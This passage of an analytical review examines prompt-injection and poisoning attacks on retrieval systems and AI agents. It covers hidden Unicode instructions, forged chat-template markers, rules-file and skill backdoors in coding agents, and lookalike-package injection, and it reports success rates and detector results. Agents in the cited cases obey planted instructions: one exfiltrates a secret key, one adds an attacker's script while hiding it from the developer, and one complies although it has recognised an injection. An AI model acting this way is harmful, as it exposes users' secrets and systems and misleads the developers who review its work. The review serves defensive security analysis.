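For each of 500 questions per collection, the team planted five texts. An embedding search returned 100 candidates, the reranker chose five, and Llama 3 8B answered. An attack succeeded if the first sentence of the answer contained the wrong answer. These are the results with the MiniLM reranker:

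| Collection | Success, unedited | Success, edited | Planted texts among the final five | Average number of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 63.0% | 72.2% | 2.8 → 4.2 | 5.3 |
| MS MARCO (Bing queries) | 40.6% | 53.0% | 1.6 → 2.8 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 73.2% | 72.8% | 4.1 → 4.4 | 1.4 |

The edits changed about 1% of the text in the first two collections and 0.3% in HotpotQA. They didn't help in HotpotQA because the unedited texts already held four of the five places. Many of these texts presumably reached the preset score immediately, which would explain why the program made so few edits.

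Most of the success in every row comes from the fluent false paragraph, which contains no altered characters. The effect of the character edits depends on the rest of the system. On Natural Questions, they raised success by 16 percentage points with Qwen2.5 7B as the answering model and 19 with Gemma 9B, compared with 9 for Llama. Llama's gain disappeared when the search returned 40 candidates instead of 100 (76.4% unedited, 76.0% edited), because the planted texts competed with fewer other texts. Without a reranker, the edits lowered Llama's success rate from 91.8% to 82.2%.

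Character edits help much more when the original text ranks badly. CorruptRAG-AS, an older attack, presents the right answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as the update. With a reranker, its success rate on Natural Questions rose from 3.0% to 42.4% after about 20 edits per text, nearly four times as many as P³A needed. The attack's real effect without edits may be close to zero, because the model sometimes gives the attacker's wrong answer without seeing any planted text. On MS MARCO, explicit instructions had a measured success rate of 4.8% even though no planted text reached the model.

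The program needs the reranker's weights, which the operator of a private system doesn't publish. An attacker could tune the edits on a different reranker and hope that they carry over. Yang and colleagues tested this and call the transferability strong, but they compare the results with success on the original reranker. The unedited text is a more useful comparison:

| Collection and target reranker | Unedited | Tuned on the other reranker | Tuned on the target |
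|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, ELECTRA | 51.2% | 51.4% | 58.2% |
| MS MARCO, MiniLM | 40.6% | 39.4% | 53.0% |
| HotpotQA, ELECTRA | 67.4% | 65.8% | 68.0% |
| HotpotQA, MiniLM | 73.2% | 70.6% | 72.8% |

Edits tuned on one reranker did not help against a different one, and in three of the four cases the edited texts did slightly worse than unedited ones. On Natural Questions, planted texts with edits tuned on ELECTRA took 57% of the final places under MiniLM, compared with 56% for unedited texts and 84% for texts with edits tuned on MiniLM. The planted texts' success under a different reranker therefore came from the false paragraph itself rather than the edits.

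The edits might transfer better if the attacker tuned them on a model more similar to the target. Many operators start from a public reranker and train it further on their own documents, so an attacker who guesses the starting point could tune the edits on the public version. The transfer test covered only two different models, so it doesn't show how well edits transfer from a public model to its retrained copy.

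The edited texts are also easier to notice than you would expect from the small percentages. Yang and colleagues describe them as natural and readable, but their published example has missing letters, and stray digits and brackets in the middle of words. A wiki editor would probably notice these errors, though someone who reads only the final answer wouldn't see them.

A common way to detect manipulated text is to measure its perplexity, or how improbable the wording is according to a language model. The team reports that perplexity doesn't reliably separate planted documents from genuine ones, but it tested only the unedited paragraphs. Broken words usually raise perplexity, so this check could work better on the edited versions. Rewording the question, which stopped EmoRAG completely, lowered P³A's success rate only from 72.2% to 63.8%, because the planted text is about the right subject.

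### Wrong answers and obeyed instructions

GARAG, EmoRAG and P³A all aim to make the model give a wrong answer. None of them needs the model to follow an instruction from the document, so by a strict definition they aren't prompt injection. The model answers from the retrieved text, as its operator wants, but that text is false or damaged. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, similarly divides planted documents into those that serve as misleading evidence, those that appear only when a question contains a trigger, and those that carry instructions.

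An attack's goal affects how often it works. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, asked five models to turn supplier documents into records such as safety summaries and customs forms. They planted several kinds of attack in ordinary language, either in the document or at the end of the prompt, and searched the output for text showing that the attack had worked. Attempts to falsify a fact succeeded in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, while attempts to override the original instructions succeeded in 36% to 58%.

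The gap between overrides and falsifications was widest for the models that best resisted overrides. A Claude Sonnet model followed none of the overrides but accepted 45% of the falsifications, while GPT-4o followed 30% of the overrides and accepted all of the falsifications. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents doesn't teach it to judge which claims in them are true.

The two categories overlap, however. Watson and colleagues explain that their falsification attacks told the model that a value was incorrect and needed changing, which is a mild instruction. A document that simply contains the wrong value might succeed even more often, since there is nothing for the model to refuse. Across all kinds of attack, 57.0% of those in documents succeeded, but the experiment had no search step, so every document was certain to reach the model.

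In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, explicit instructions failed mainly because the reranker kept them from reaching the model. Without a reranker, Llama 3 gave the attacker's answer on 67.2% of questions, so it often obeyed the instructions it received. With the reranker, planted instructions made up fewer than one in a thousand of the passages finally selected. CorruptRAG-AS was excluded almost as completely until character edits got it past the reranker. The same edits might work for explicit instructions, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that combination.

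A search might still find a document that contains an instruction in invisible characters, because the visible text could match the question perfectly. A reranker might also ignore the hidden characters, as some detectors do. The model would then have to receive the characters, decode them and follow the instruction. None of the experiments described here tests all of these steps together. The steps matter most when the system that reads the document can also take actions based on it.

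## How tool use changes whether hidden text is read and obeyed

A tool is a program that a language model can call, for example to run code, open a file or send an email. Tools can help a hidden-text attack in two ways. A model that can run code can decode characters it couldn't interpret by itself, and a model that can send email or move money can act on the decoded instruction instead of only writing a wrong answer.

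### From ignored characters to a decoded message

Without tools, a model has to infer each hidden letter from unfamiliar tokens, and it usually just answers the visible text. With a tool that runs code, it can decode the message in four steps:

1. The model notices the hidden characters, or something in its prompt points them out.
2. It copies them into a short program.
3. The program converts them into ordinary letters and returns the result.
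4. The model reads the result as plain text and either follows it or doesn't.

Steps 2 and 3 are easy for a model that writes code well, since decoding tag characters takes only one subtraction per character. The model can then read the decoded message as easily as any other text.

Marcus Graves measured the effect of such a tool in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, using 30 trivia questions. Each question contained a hidden instruction, between its first and second words, to give a particular wrong answer. Five models answered the questions with and without a tool for running Python code, for a total of 8,308 outputs, including controls with no hidden text. An output counted as compliant if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one. These are the compliance rates over both encodings, Unicode tags and zero-width binary:

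| Model | Without tools | With code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Compliant answers typically came with explicit decoding code, which is good evidence that the tool caused the increase. The code also leaves a record for defenders to check, and Graves suggests flagging programs that decode Unicode this way.

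The compliance rates with tools may be slightly too low. On questions with no hidden text, Haiku's measured accuracy fell from 82% to 62% when it had the tool. Graves attributes the drop to wordier answers that the automatic grader failed to match, and the grader could have missed some compliance for the same reason.

### How much the hints contributed

For three quarters of the hidden instructions, the system prompt either told the model which code points encoded a hidden instruction or gave the complete decoding rules. For the remaining quarter, the model received no hint.

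Without hints, the models' compliance rates ranged from 0% to 11% with tools and never exceeded 1.1% without them. The averages in the table therefore combine very low rates with very high ones. If each test condition had the same number of cases, Sonnet's 71.2% average implies that it complied in more than 90% of the hinted cases when it had the tool.

The hinted results show what these models can decode when someone asks them to. They are a poor estimate of the risk from a planted document, because its author normally can't write in the system prompt. An operator who tells a model that a message contains a hidden instruction and explains how to decode it also gives the model some reason to think it should follow the instruction. The attacker could put the hint in the document, but a visible hint would alert human readers.

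Graves argues that the hinted cases represent some attackers, such as those who control a tool description or a plugin's configuration that becomes part of the prompt. This is realistic in systems that load third-party tools, but an attacker who can put readable text there may be able to give the model the instruction directly.

Unhinted agents might also decode hidden text during ordinary work. For example, if a developer asks why two identical-looking strings don't match, the agent has good reason to print their code points. *Reverse CAPTCHA* used only trivia questions, which give a model no reason to inspect the characters, so its unhinted rates may underestimate the rates in tasks like this.

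The paper also ranks the models by lower totals labelled as results with tools: 47.4% for Sonnet, 30.1% for Opus, 25.0% for Haiku, 10.3% for GPT-5.2 and 0.9% for GPT-4o-mini. The label is almost certainly wrong, and the totals cover runs both with and without tools. The paper gives separate rates for harmless and adversarial wording, averaged over both kinds of run. Three of the four hint conditions used harmless wording, and weighting the two rates three to one gives close to the same totals, at 47.7%, 30.0%, 25.0%, 10.4% and 0.9%. The table above has the correct figures for runs with tools.

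The raw rates for harmless and adversarial wording aren't directly comparable, because every adversarial case came with full decoding rules, while a third of the harmless cases had no hint. Sonnet obeyed the adversarial version, which told it to ignore all previous instructions, in 59.6% of cases and the harmless version in 43.7%. Leaving out the unhinted cases raises Sonnet's harmless rate to roughly 63% to 66%, so the adversarial wording probably didn't help. The same correction gives Opus a harmless rate of 45% to 48%, about twice its adversarial rate of 23.9%. An attacker may therefore do better to make a hidden instruction sound harmless.

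### Which models read which encoding

The two encodings worked on different models. These rates combine the runs with and without tools:

| Model | Zero-width binary | Unicode tags |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.5% | 0.1% |

With tools, hints and harmless wording, Opus followed 100% of the instructions in tags, and GPT-5.2 followed 69% to 70% of those in zero-width binary. Graves concludes that OpenAI's models decode zero-width binary and Anthropic's do better with tags. The results clearly support this for GPT-5.2 but not for Haiku, which did slightly better with zero-width binary.

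GPT-5.2 more likely fails with tags because OpenAI's software removes them before the model receives them than because it lacks the skill to decode them. Tags are the simpler code, and a model that can write a decoder for zero-width binary can write one for tags. If the software does remove tags, neither hints nor tools would help. The copying test by Li and colleagues supports this explanation, since the number of invisible characters ChatGPT reproduced was almost exactly the number of non-tag characters in their set. But that test used the ChatGPT website and Graves used OpenAI's programming interface, and the two may filter text differently.

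Some models read tags without any decoding program. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* reports that the latest Gemini models at the time did so "quite reliably". Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* reports that the coding model SWE-1 seemed to detect the characters but couldn't yet interpret them as instructions. *Reverse CAPTCHA* tested neither Gemini nor SWE-1, so the low rates it found without hints may not apply to other companies' models.

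In an early case from February 2024, the researchers Hazem Elsayad and Joseph Thacker showed that a bug report could manipulate Hai, the AI assistant of the bug bounty company HackerOne. *Discovering an Invisible Prompt Injection in HackerOne’s GenAI* (Matthews, 2024) describes their test. The visible report was about a website flaw that would normally rate as medium severity, and hidden tags contained further instructions. When someone asked Hai to suggest a severity, it rated the flaw critical, which would have earned the highest reward. Its replies also described Elsayad's reports as always excellent and, if the discussion went on long enough, suggested legal action against HackerOne.

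The two accounts of the repair differ. Matthews mentions only new instructions to Hai and presents character filtering as a recommendation from Elsayad's employer. Croft, in *Silent Characters, Loud Breaks*, reports that HackerOne changed the instructions and filtered characters, confirmed the fix in a retest and paid the two researchers $2,500. Neither account gives the number of attempts, so the case shows that the attack could work but not how often it would.

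Hai only recommended a rating, and a person could still have rejected it. That person would have had trouble finding out why Hai recommended it so strongly, because the report looked normal.

### Hidden text in an agent that can act

In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), Ying, Wu and colleagues at Tencent tested a larger part of the attack chain. They ran the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek Harness, open-source software that connects a model to tools and runs it as an agent. In each run, the user made a harmless request and the agent opened content containing an injected instruction. The tools, such as those for sending email, running commands and transferring money, were simulations that recorded each attempt and returned a made-up result.

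The team combined 16 kinds of content with 35 attack goals and 13 wordings of the instruction, and delivered each combination in two modes. In text mode, the agent received a textual version of the content, while in file mode the team built or modified a file in the relevant format and then extracted its text. That makes 14,560 runs, 455 for each kind of content in each mode.

A program checked each run against fixed rules. An attack that required an action succeeded fully only if the agent called the right tool with the expected details, such as the attacker's address. These are some of the success rates:

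| Content | Text mode | File mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Unicode | 0.0% | 25.5% |
| Skills | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Chat messages | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| Documents | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Web pages | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Code comments | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| All 16 kinds | 5.1% | 6.2% |

Hidden Unicode had both the lowest success rate, with no successes in text mode, and the highest, with 116 in file mode. It also accounts for file mode's higher overall rate. Excluding it, attacks succeeded 4.9% of the time in file mode and 5.4% in text mode.

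It is unclear whether the model read any hidden characters in those 116 runs. Ying and colleagues say that file mode extracts "the model-visible material", but they don't show what the extraction produced from hidden Unicode. The program might have passed the characters on unchanged or converted them into ordinary letters.

Conversion by the extraction program seems more likely. The agent's command tool was simulated, so the agent apparently couldn't have run a decoder. If the model could read the characters unaided, it should also have succeeded at least occasionally in text mode, assuming text mode delivered the same characters. If the extraction program did convert them, the 25.5% rate is evidence of how dangerous it is for a file reader to decode hidden text, but not of whether the model can decode it. Conversion alone doesn't explain why the rate was so much higher than for ordinary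 documents. Perhaps the extracted instruction stood out more than one buried in a page of text.

### Answers and actions

A second judge, a language model that read the complete record of each run, found full success in 5.3% of all runs, compared with 5.6% under the fixed rules. It found partial compliance more often (7.3% against 2.0%), for example when the agent changed its plans but didn't complete the attack.

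Ying and colleagues don't report the second judge's verdicts on hidden Unicode separately, so the 25.5% rests on the fixed rules alone. Across all attacks, the second judge counted slightly more full successes than the rules did in text mode (about 379 against 370) but fewer in file mode (about 393 against 449). Some of the file-mode difference may come from hidden Unicode runs in which the rules matched a word or a tool call but the agent didn't actually do what the attacker wanted. The published totals are not enough to confirm this.

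The attacker's goal mattered far more than the choice of judge. Three of the 35 goals only required the agent to output a set phrase, and the second judge rated 35.7% of those runs as full successes. The other 32 required an action such as sending an email, and only 2.5% of those runs succeeded. The three output goals made up less than a tenth of the runs but produced more than half of the full successes. The same agent would have looked much easier to attack on a benchmark with more output goals.

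Hidden Unicode in file mode doesn't fit this pattern. Only 39 of its 455 runs had an output goal, so even if all 39 succeeded, at least 77 of the 116 successes involved an action. That is a success rate of at least 18.5% on action goals under the fixed rules. The extraction program's output, whatever it contained, made the agent act unusually often.

Instructions in ordinary letters also had high success rates in both modes when they arrived in a skill, a reusable set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular type of task. This is probably because agents are supposed to follow skills. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (2026) describes a skill for summarising PDFs that contained a processing record with several fields. Together, the fields formed an instruction to send out a contact list, and the agent called the simulated email tool. Both judges counted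 this as a full success. Instructions in code comments, by contrast, succeeded in only 16 of 455 runs in each mode.

The instruction's wording also mattered. Unmodified instructions succeeded 5.5% to 5.9% of the time, depending on the mode and the judge. Obfuscated instructions reached 13.6% under the fixed rules but about 9% under the second judge, because the fixed rules sometimes counted the right tool call or word as a success when the agent hadn't completed the attack. The most effective method used plain language and presented the attacker's goal as the last step of an already finished task. It succeeded about 16% to 17% of the time under both judges.

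These rates all come from one model in a developer preview, without extra protections. They are more useful for comparing routes into an agent than for predicting how often a finished product would fail.

### Changing the markers that separate speakers

Character edits can also affect an agent through the markers that identify text as coming from the operator, the user or a tool. Each model family has its own set, called a chat template. Developers train models to prioritize operator and user messages over text that a tool returns. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) put forged markers in tool results so that an injected instruction appeared to come from the operator or the user.

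The forged markers raised the average attack success rate from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, and from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent, another test of agents with tools. An attack on AgentDojo succeeded only if the agent carried out every step of the injected task, so the AgentDojo rates measure completed actions, not just wrong answers.

An obvious defence is to delete anything in a tool result that looks like a marker. Chang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get around such a filter by randomly deleting, replacing or inserting characters, changing 10% of the template each time. The edited markers still worked better than plain injections on all three models tested. Inserting characters usually weakened the attack least.

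Homoglyphs gave a very different result. These are the success rates on AgentDojo:

| Model | Plain injection | Exact markers | Markers in homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 17.5% | 54.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-oss | 0.3% | 51.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama-4 | 1.0% | 17.2% | 1.5% |

Writing the markers in homoglyphs removed nearly all of their effect, although a person would hardly notice the change. Chang and colleagues explain this by comparing the models' internal representations. By that measure, the homoglyph versions were less similar to a model's own template than any other company's template was. The attack generally worked better when the forged template was more similar to the model's own.

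Random edits may have worked better partly because they left some markers intact. If each character has a 10% chance of being changed, a twelve-character marker has a 28% chance of surviving intact, and each attack contained several markers. A filter that looks for exact markers would still catch the intact ones. The team measured only how the models responded to edited markers, so the experiment doesn't show that the edits get past a filter.

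Two detectors, from Protect AI and Lakera, reduced the success of forged markers. They also made the agents fail more of the users' own tasks, because a single flag removed the whole tool result, including the information the user had asked for. A filter that removes only the markers would avoid these failures. It could also catch markers with a few altered characters, since a forged marker has to stay close to the original for the model to recognise it.

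## Attacks planted in repositories for coding agents

A coding agent usually works in a repository, the shared files that hold a project's code, documentation and settings. Many projects accept changes from strangers. A contributor proposes a change in a pull request, which shows the altered lines, and a maintainer reads them before accepting or rejecting it. An attacker who plants an instruction this way has to get it past a person before it reaches a model.

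### From a contributed file to altered code

Many agents load a rules file at the start of every session. This is a text file with a name such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules, in which a team tells the agent how to write code for the project. Developers often copy rules files from public collections. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, described how researchers at the company Pillar Security used such a file to attack two popular AI coding tools. They called the attack the Rules File Backdoor. With Cursor, it works like this:

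1. The attacker writes a rules file that looks like harmless advice on making web pages. Invisible characters in the file contain a further instruction.
2. The attacker offers the file to a project or a public collection. Reviewers on GitHub see only the harmless advice, because the pull request page doesn't display the invisible characters.
3. A developer who has the file in a project asks Cursor's agent for a simple web page.
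4. Cursor gives the model the rules file along with the request. The hidden text describes adding a certain script as a security requirement and tells the model not to mention it.
5. The agent writes a page that loads a script from the attacker's site, and its reply to the developer leaves the script out.

Every later session in the project loads the same instruction, and so do sessions in any copy of the repository.

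Invisible characters are more useful to an attacker in a repository than in a chat window or a document collection, because people are supposed to read changes to a repository before accepting them. Rules files are also a better place for an injection than most, because the agent loads them in order to follow them. An injected line only has to look like another rule, and doesn't have to overcome the training that teaches models to treat web pages as data. Agents load skills in order to follow them too, and skills were among the more effective routes in Tencent's test of DeepSeek Harness.

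The attack hides the instruction, but the generated page contains the script in ordinary letters, so a developer who reads the new code can find it. The script is easy to find in a short page and much harder to find in a change that touches dozens of files. Karliner also expects developers to trust generated code too readily, which is a bigger problem when the agent doesn't mention that it added the script.

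Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility and kept to that position after a more detailed demonstration. GitHub answered on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May, however, GitHub began displaying a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning can help reviewers on the site notice the attack, but it doesn't help a developer who gets the file somewhere else.

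Karliner doesn't name the models or report the number of attempts, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how often it works. The article's description of the hidden text as fully readable by AI models is also too general, since *Reverse CAPTCHA* found large differences between models and between encodings.

### From a file to a command

An agent that can run commands may do damage before anyone reads its code. In 2025, Johann Rehberger demonstrated this with Unicode tags in three coding agents:

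| Agent | Model | What the hidden text made it do | Reported | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf Cascade | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Call a web tool after reading a file that looked empty | 30 May | Acknowledged the report, later said it was working on fixes |
| Amp | Unknown, probably Claude or Gemini | Find a secret key and send it out | 14 June | Removed the characters from the input |
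| Amazon Q Developer | Claude | Run a command on the developer's computer | 5 July | Declared the problem resolved by 8 August |

Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes the most complete attack sequence. The agent read the hidden text, searched the computer's settings for a key, put the key into a web address and opened it, which sent the key to the attacker's server. Rehberger had to describe the key vaguely, because models often refuse a direct request to put a secret into a web address. An attacker who hides an instruction from people therefore still has to get the model to accept it.

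The attack on Amazon Q, an extension with more than a million downloads, needed a second flaw. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, Rehberger exploited how the agent handled a file-search program that can also launch other programs. An attacker could have exploited the same flaw with visible text. In the Windsurf report, Embrace The Red rates invisible instructions as less severe than tools that run without approval. That ranking seems right, because an approval step could stop the command however the attacker wrote the instruction.

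The hidden instructions also worked less reliably than plain text on Amazon Q, since the newest Claude models at the time sometimes refused them. Rehberger got better results with Amazon Q and Amp by putting a short visible phrase before the hidden characters ("Do this now:" for Amp). Such a phrase acts much like the hints in *Reverse CAPTCHA*. Windsurf showed the hidden text in a small preview pane, although the main editor window looked empty.

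Like the Pillar demonstration, these reports show that an attack worked on a particular version of a product, and none gives a success rate. Amp and Amazon Q have since fixed the problem, while Windsurf had only promised a fix when Rehberger last updated the report. Rehberger also found that OpenAI removed tag characters before its models received them. Products built on Claude, Gemini or Grok, however, had to filter these characters themselves.

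### Skill files

Skills are a newer way to attack an agent. The agent has each skill's name and short description from the start. *SkillGate* (2026) explains that the agent loads the rest when it judges the skill relevant. Many skills come from public collections, so an attacker can publish one and wait for people to install it.

In a February 2026 test described in Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, Rehberger copied a skill on security practices from OpenAI's curated collection and added one line of tag characters. When a user ran the copy in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent printed a test phrase, then downloaded and ran a script. Rehberger had switched on automatic approval of commands. The attack also worked in GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model.

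When Rehberger repeated the test about a week later, on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the hidden characters and refused. It was unclear whether Anthropic had intended this. The claude.ai website had no such protection for skills at the time. A vendor can change the outcome within days and without an announcement, so an older demonstration is poor evidence about a current product.

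Attackers can also hide malicious content in skills without using unusual characters. *When Skills Lie* (2026) puts instructions in HTML comments, as attackers can do in web pages too. A reviewer who opens the raw file can read them. *PhantomSkill* (2026) leaves the written instructions harmless and puts the malicious code in a script that comes with the skill. The agent then runs that code as a normal step of the task, without having to obey a suspicious instruction.

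### What real attackers have done

Real attackers have begun to plant rules files. The Hacker News (2026) describes a campaign called TrapDoor, first seen on 22 May 2026, which spread password-stealing software through more than 34 packages (ready-made code that developers download and reuse) on three public registries. The attackers also opened pull requests that added .cursorrules and CLAUDE.md files to popular AI projects, including LangChain and browser-use. The files contained hidden instructions for coding agents to run a "security scan" that would find secrets and send them to the attackers.

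The security company Socket thinks the attackers were probably testing whether projects would accept such files as ordinary contributions, which matches the first steps of the Rules File Backdoor. TrapDoor confirms that attackers have tried this route, but The Hacker News doesn't say whether they used invisible characters to hide the instructions. It also doesn't report that any maintainer accepted a file or that any agent followed its instructions.

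In February 2026, Rehberger scanned OpenAI's skill collection and the public collection for the OpenClaw agent and found no malicious hidden text. Both contained invisible characters, mostly in emoji, along with a few test files for security scanners. Knostic, a security company, lists the Rules File Backdoor among "real campaigns", but it was a demonstration by the Pillar researchers.

Some well-known attacks on source code also use invisible characters but aren't prompt injection. Trojan Source, which became public in 2021, uses direction controls. Hive Security explains that these can make malicious code look like a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips. The compiler, which turns source code into a form the computer can run, processes the characters in their stored order, where the code lies outside the comment and therefore runs. A language model also receives the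 characters in stored order, which may make it harder to fool than a person reading the screen.

GlassWorm, which the security company Koi discovered in October 2025, hides whole pieces of code in invisible characters that do nothing until a short visible program decodes and runs them. Briefly's *Supply-chain attack using invisible code hits GitHub and other repositories* reports that in past incidents the decoded code fetched a second program that could steal passwords and access tokens. Knostic reports at least 35,800 installations, and Hive Security counts more than 150 affected GitHub repositories.

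GlassWorm can infect a computer that has no AI software, because its hidden text is executable code. Its installation count is good evidence that invisible characters get past reviewers and scanners, but not that language models obey hidden instructions.

### How often visible instructions succeed

The best measurements of attacks through rules files use text that anyone can read. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the planted text is an instruction to replace a well-known Python package with an attacker-controlled lookalike, such as "numpy_hl" for "numpy". The lookalikes in the study were harmless copies that printed a message when run.

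The PackHallu program writes the planted text by trial and error. It uses a language model to criticise the current version, propose a strategy and write three new versions. It then tests each one on ten sample tasks with a simulated agent and counts how often the lookalike's name appears in the agent's reasoning, tool calls or code. It keeps the five best versions and repeats this for 20 rounds. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's agent.

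The team then put the finished text in rules files for real agents, with all requests for human approval switched off. It measured how often the generated code imported the lookalike, and how often the code also ran and triggered the message. These are averages over five packages, for text that the team had tuned on a different agent or model:

| Agent and model | Lookalike imported | Lookalike ran |
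|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 88.2% | 86.6% |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 84.2% | 82.9% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.6% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.2% | 43.1% |

In another test, Wang and colleagues kept one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and moved the text to five other agents. They report import rates above 50% in 88% of the 25 combinations of agent and package, but two of the combinations they counted were at exactly 50%, so the correct share is 80%. The numpy results are the least certain in the study because the paper gives an import rate of 81.8% in two places and 24.7% in a third for the same agent and model.

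All of these tasks asked the agent to write a new file. On RefactorBench, where agents reorganise code in existing projects, the import rate fell to 18.6% (eight of 43 tasks). With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 33%. The team thinks the rate fell because the project's code makes up most of the input and dilutes the planted text. Another possible reason is that the existing files already import the real package, so the agent has to choose one less often. Much professional programming involves changing existing code, so this lower rate is at least as relevant as the higher ones.

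The team also examined Claude Code's work on 87 numpy tasks in detail:

| What the agent did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Used the lookalike | 27 |
| Tried the lookalike, found that it wasn't installed and went back to numpy | 33 |
| Recognised the instruction as suspicious and refused | 16 |
| Used numpy without comment | 11 |

So the agent at first followed the planted instruction in 60 of the 87 tasks, or 69%, although the attack succeeded in only 31%. More attacks failed because the package was missing than because the model was suspicious. In three of the successful cases, the agent identified the text as an injection but complied anyway, apparently because it came from a rules file.

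The wording of the planted text made a large difference. On the five models in the main test, PackHallu's text led to an import in 79% of tasks, compared with 15% for a standard hand-written override. GCG, an older program that generates strings of gibberish, averaged about 7% even with full access to the model. Wang and colleagues found that the gibberish drew some of the model's attention but contained no instruction to follow. An optimised suffix of invisible characters might have the same weakness when an attack requires a specific change to the code.

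Detectors have particular trouble with rules files, because harmless ones also consist of instructions. The team tested five detectors on 100 harmless files and the same 100 files with PackHallu's text added:

| Detector | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 100% | 3% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 46% | 5% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |
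| PromptArmor, using GPT-5 | 20% | 34% |

### What hiding the text would add

If visible instructions work this well, an attacker may not need to hide them. Hiding makes a reviewer more likely to accept the file but the model less likely to obey it. It pays only if

P(accepted, hidden) × P(obeyed, hidden) > P(accepted, visible) × P(obeyed, visible)

Visible text worked on 44% of tasks in Claude Code, while the highest success rate for hidden text without hints in *Reverse CAPTCHA* was 11%. At those rates, even if reviewers accepted every file with hidden text, hiding the text would help an attacker only if reviewers accepted fewer than a quarter of the visible versions. This is only an illustration because the two rates come from different models and tasks. None of these studies measured how often reviewers reject a visible malicious rule.

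How much hiding the instruction helps an attacker probably depends on where they plant the file. The maintainers of a popular project are likely to question a pull request that adds an unfamiliar package to the rules, so hiding the instruction is useful there. A developer who copies a long rules file from a public collection may never read it, and a visible line about which package to use would look like any other company policy, so hiding it would add little.

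Hiding an attack's text from human reviewers also makes it much easier for software to catch. A long run of tag characters has almost no legitimate use in a rules file, and Rehberger's simple scanner flags any run of more than ten. By contrast, the detectors in the Wang study missed at least a fifth of the visible attacks, and PromptArmor, which missed a fifth, also flagged a third of the harmless files.

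Some attacks leave little for people or software to find. OODA Loop's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* summarises a demonstration by 0Din, a security group at Mozilla. When a user asked Claude Code to set up a repository, the agent followed the repository's ordinary-looking setup notes and ended up opening a connection that let the attacker control the computer. The repository contained no malicious code or instructions, so the attacker had nothing to hide with invisible characters.

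### Altered characters without an instruction

Character edits can also make an agent write worse code without giving it any instruction. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, altered task descriptions and existing code in two collections of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They gave the altered problems to six models, all now old, and tested the code the models wrote. They concluded that character edits generally did less harm than word edits, such as replacing words with synonyms.

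The comparison depends heavily on how the team chose the edits. For altered MBPP descriptions, Llama 3 solved 4.6% fewer problems with the median character edit and 24.1% fewer with the median word edit. But half of the word methods came from programs designed to find damaging substitutions, compared with only one of the five character methods. Separating the two approaches removes most of the difference:

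| How the edits were chosen | Loss from character edits | Loss from word edits |
|---|---|---|
| At random or by a fixed rule | 1.0–4.8% | 0.7–7.9% |
| By an attack program | 44.0% | 40.3–45.4% |

The character-level attack program was Deep Word Bug, which Hackett and colleagues also used against detectors. Some of its edits replaced a Latin e with the Cyrillic lookalike. It lowered Llama 3's results on HumanEval by only 3.2%, so the 44% loss doesn't hold even for another set of short problems. Liu and colleagues also checked a sample by hand and found that the attack programs sometimes changed a description's meaning. A model that solved the altered problem correctly would fail the original test.

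CodeGen-2B-mono seems to show the opposite pattern on MBPP, losing 33.7% with the median character edit and 0.3% with the median word edit. This is probably an error, because the paper reports that none of the model's 974 results changed under two of the six word methods, although the same edits cut the closely related CodeGen-2B-multi's score by more than half. Most likely, the team tested CodeGen-2B-mono on unaltered descriptions by mistake.

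Edits to the code itself, such as changing the case of letters in a function's name, had little effect on Llama 3. The median loss from character edits was 0.9% on HumanEval and 3.0% on MBPP. Some edits helped. Changing the indentation in HumanEval, for example, raised the share of problems CodeLlama solved from 18.9% to 56.1%.

Newer models are still sensitive to such noise. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) found measurable losses on HumanEval under most kinds of noise for leading commercial models, including GPT-5-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) argues that HumanEval and MBPP may exaggerate the problem because their short descriptions repeat so little information. On LiveCodeBench, which has fuller descriptions, changes to the prompt sometimes improved the code by removing misleading cues, and these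 gains offset the losses.

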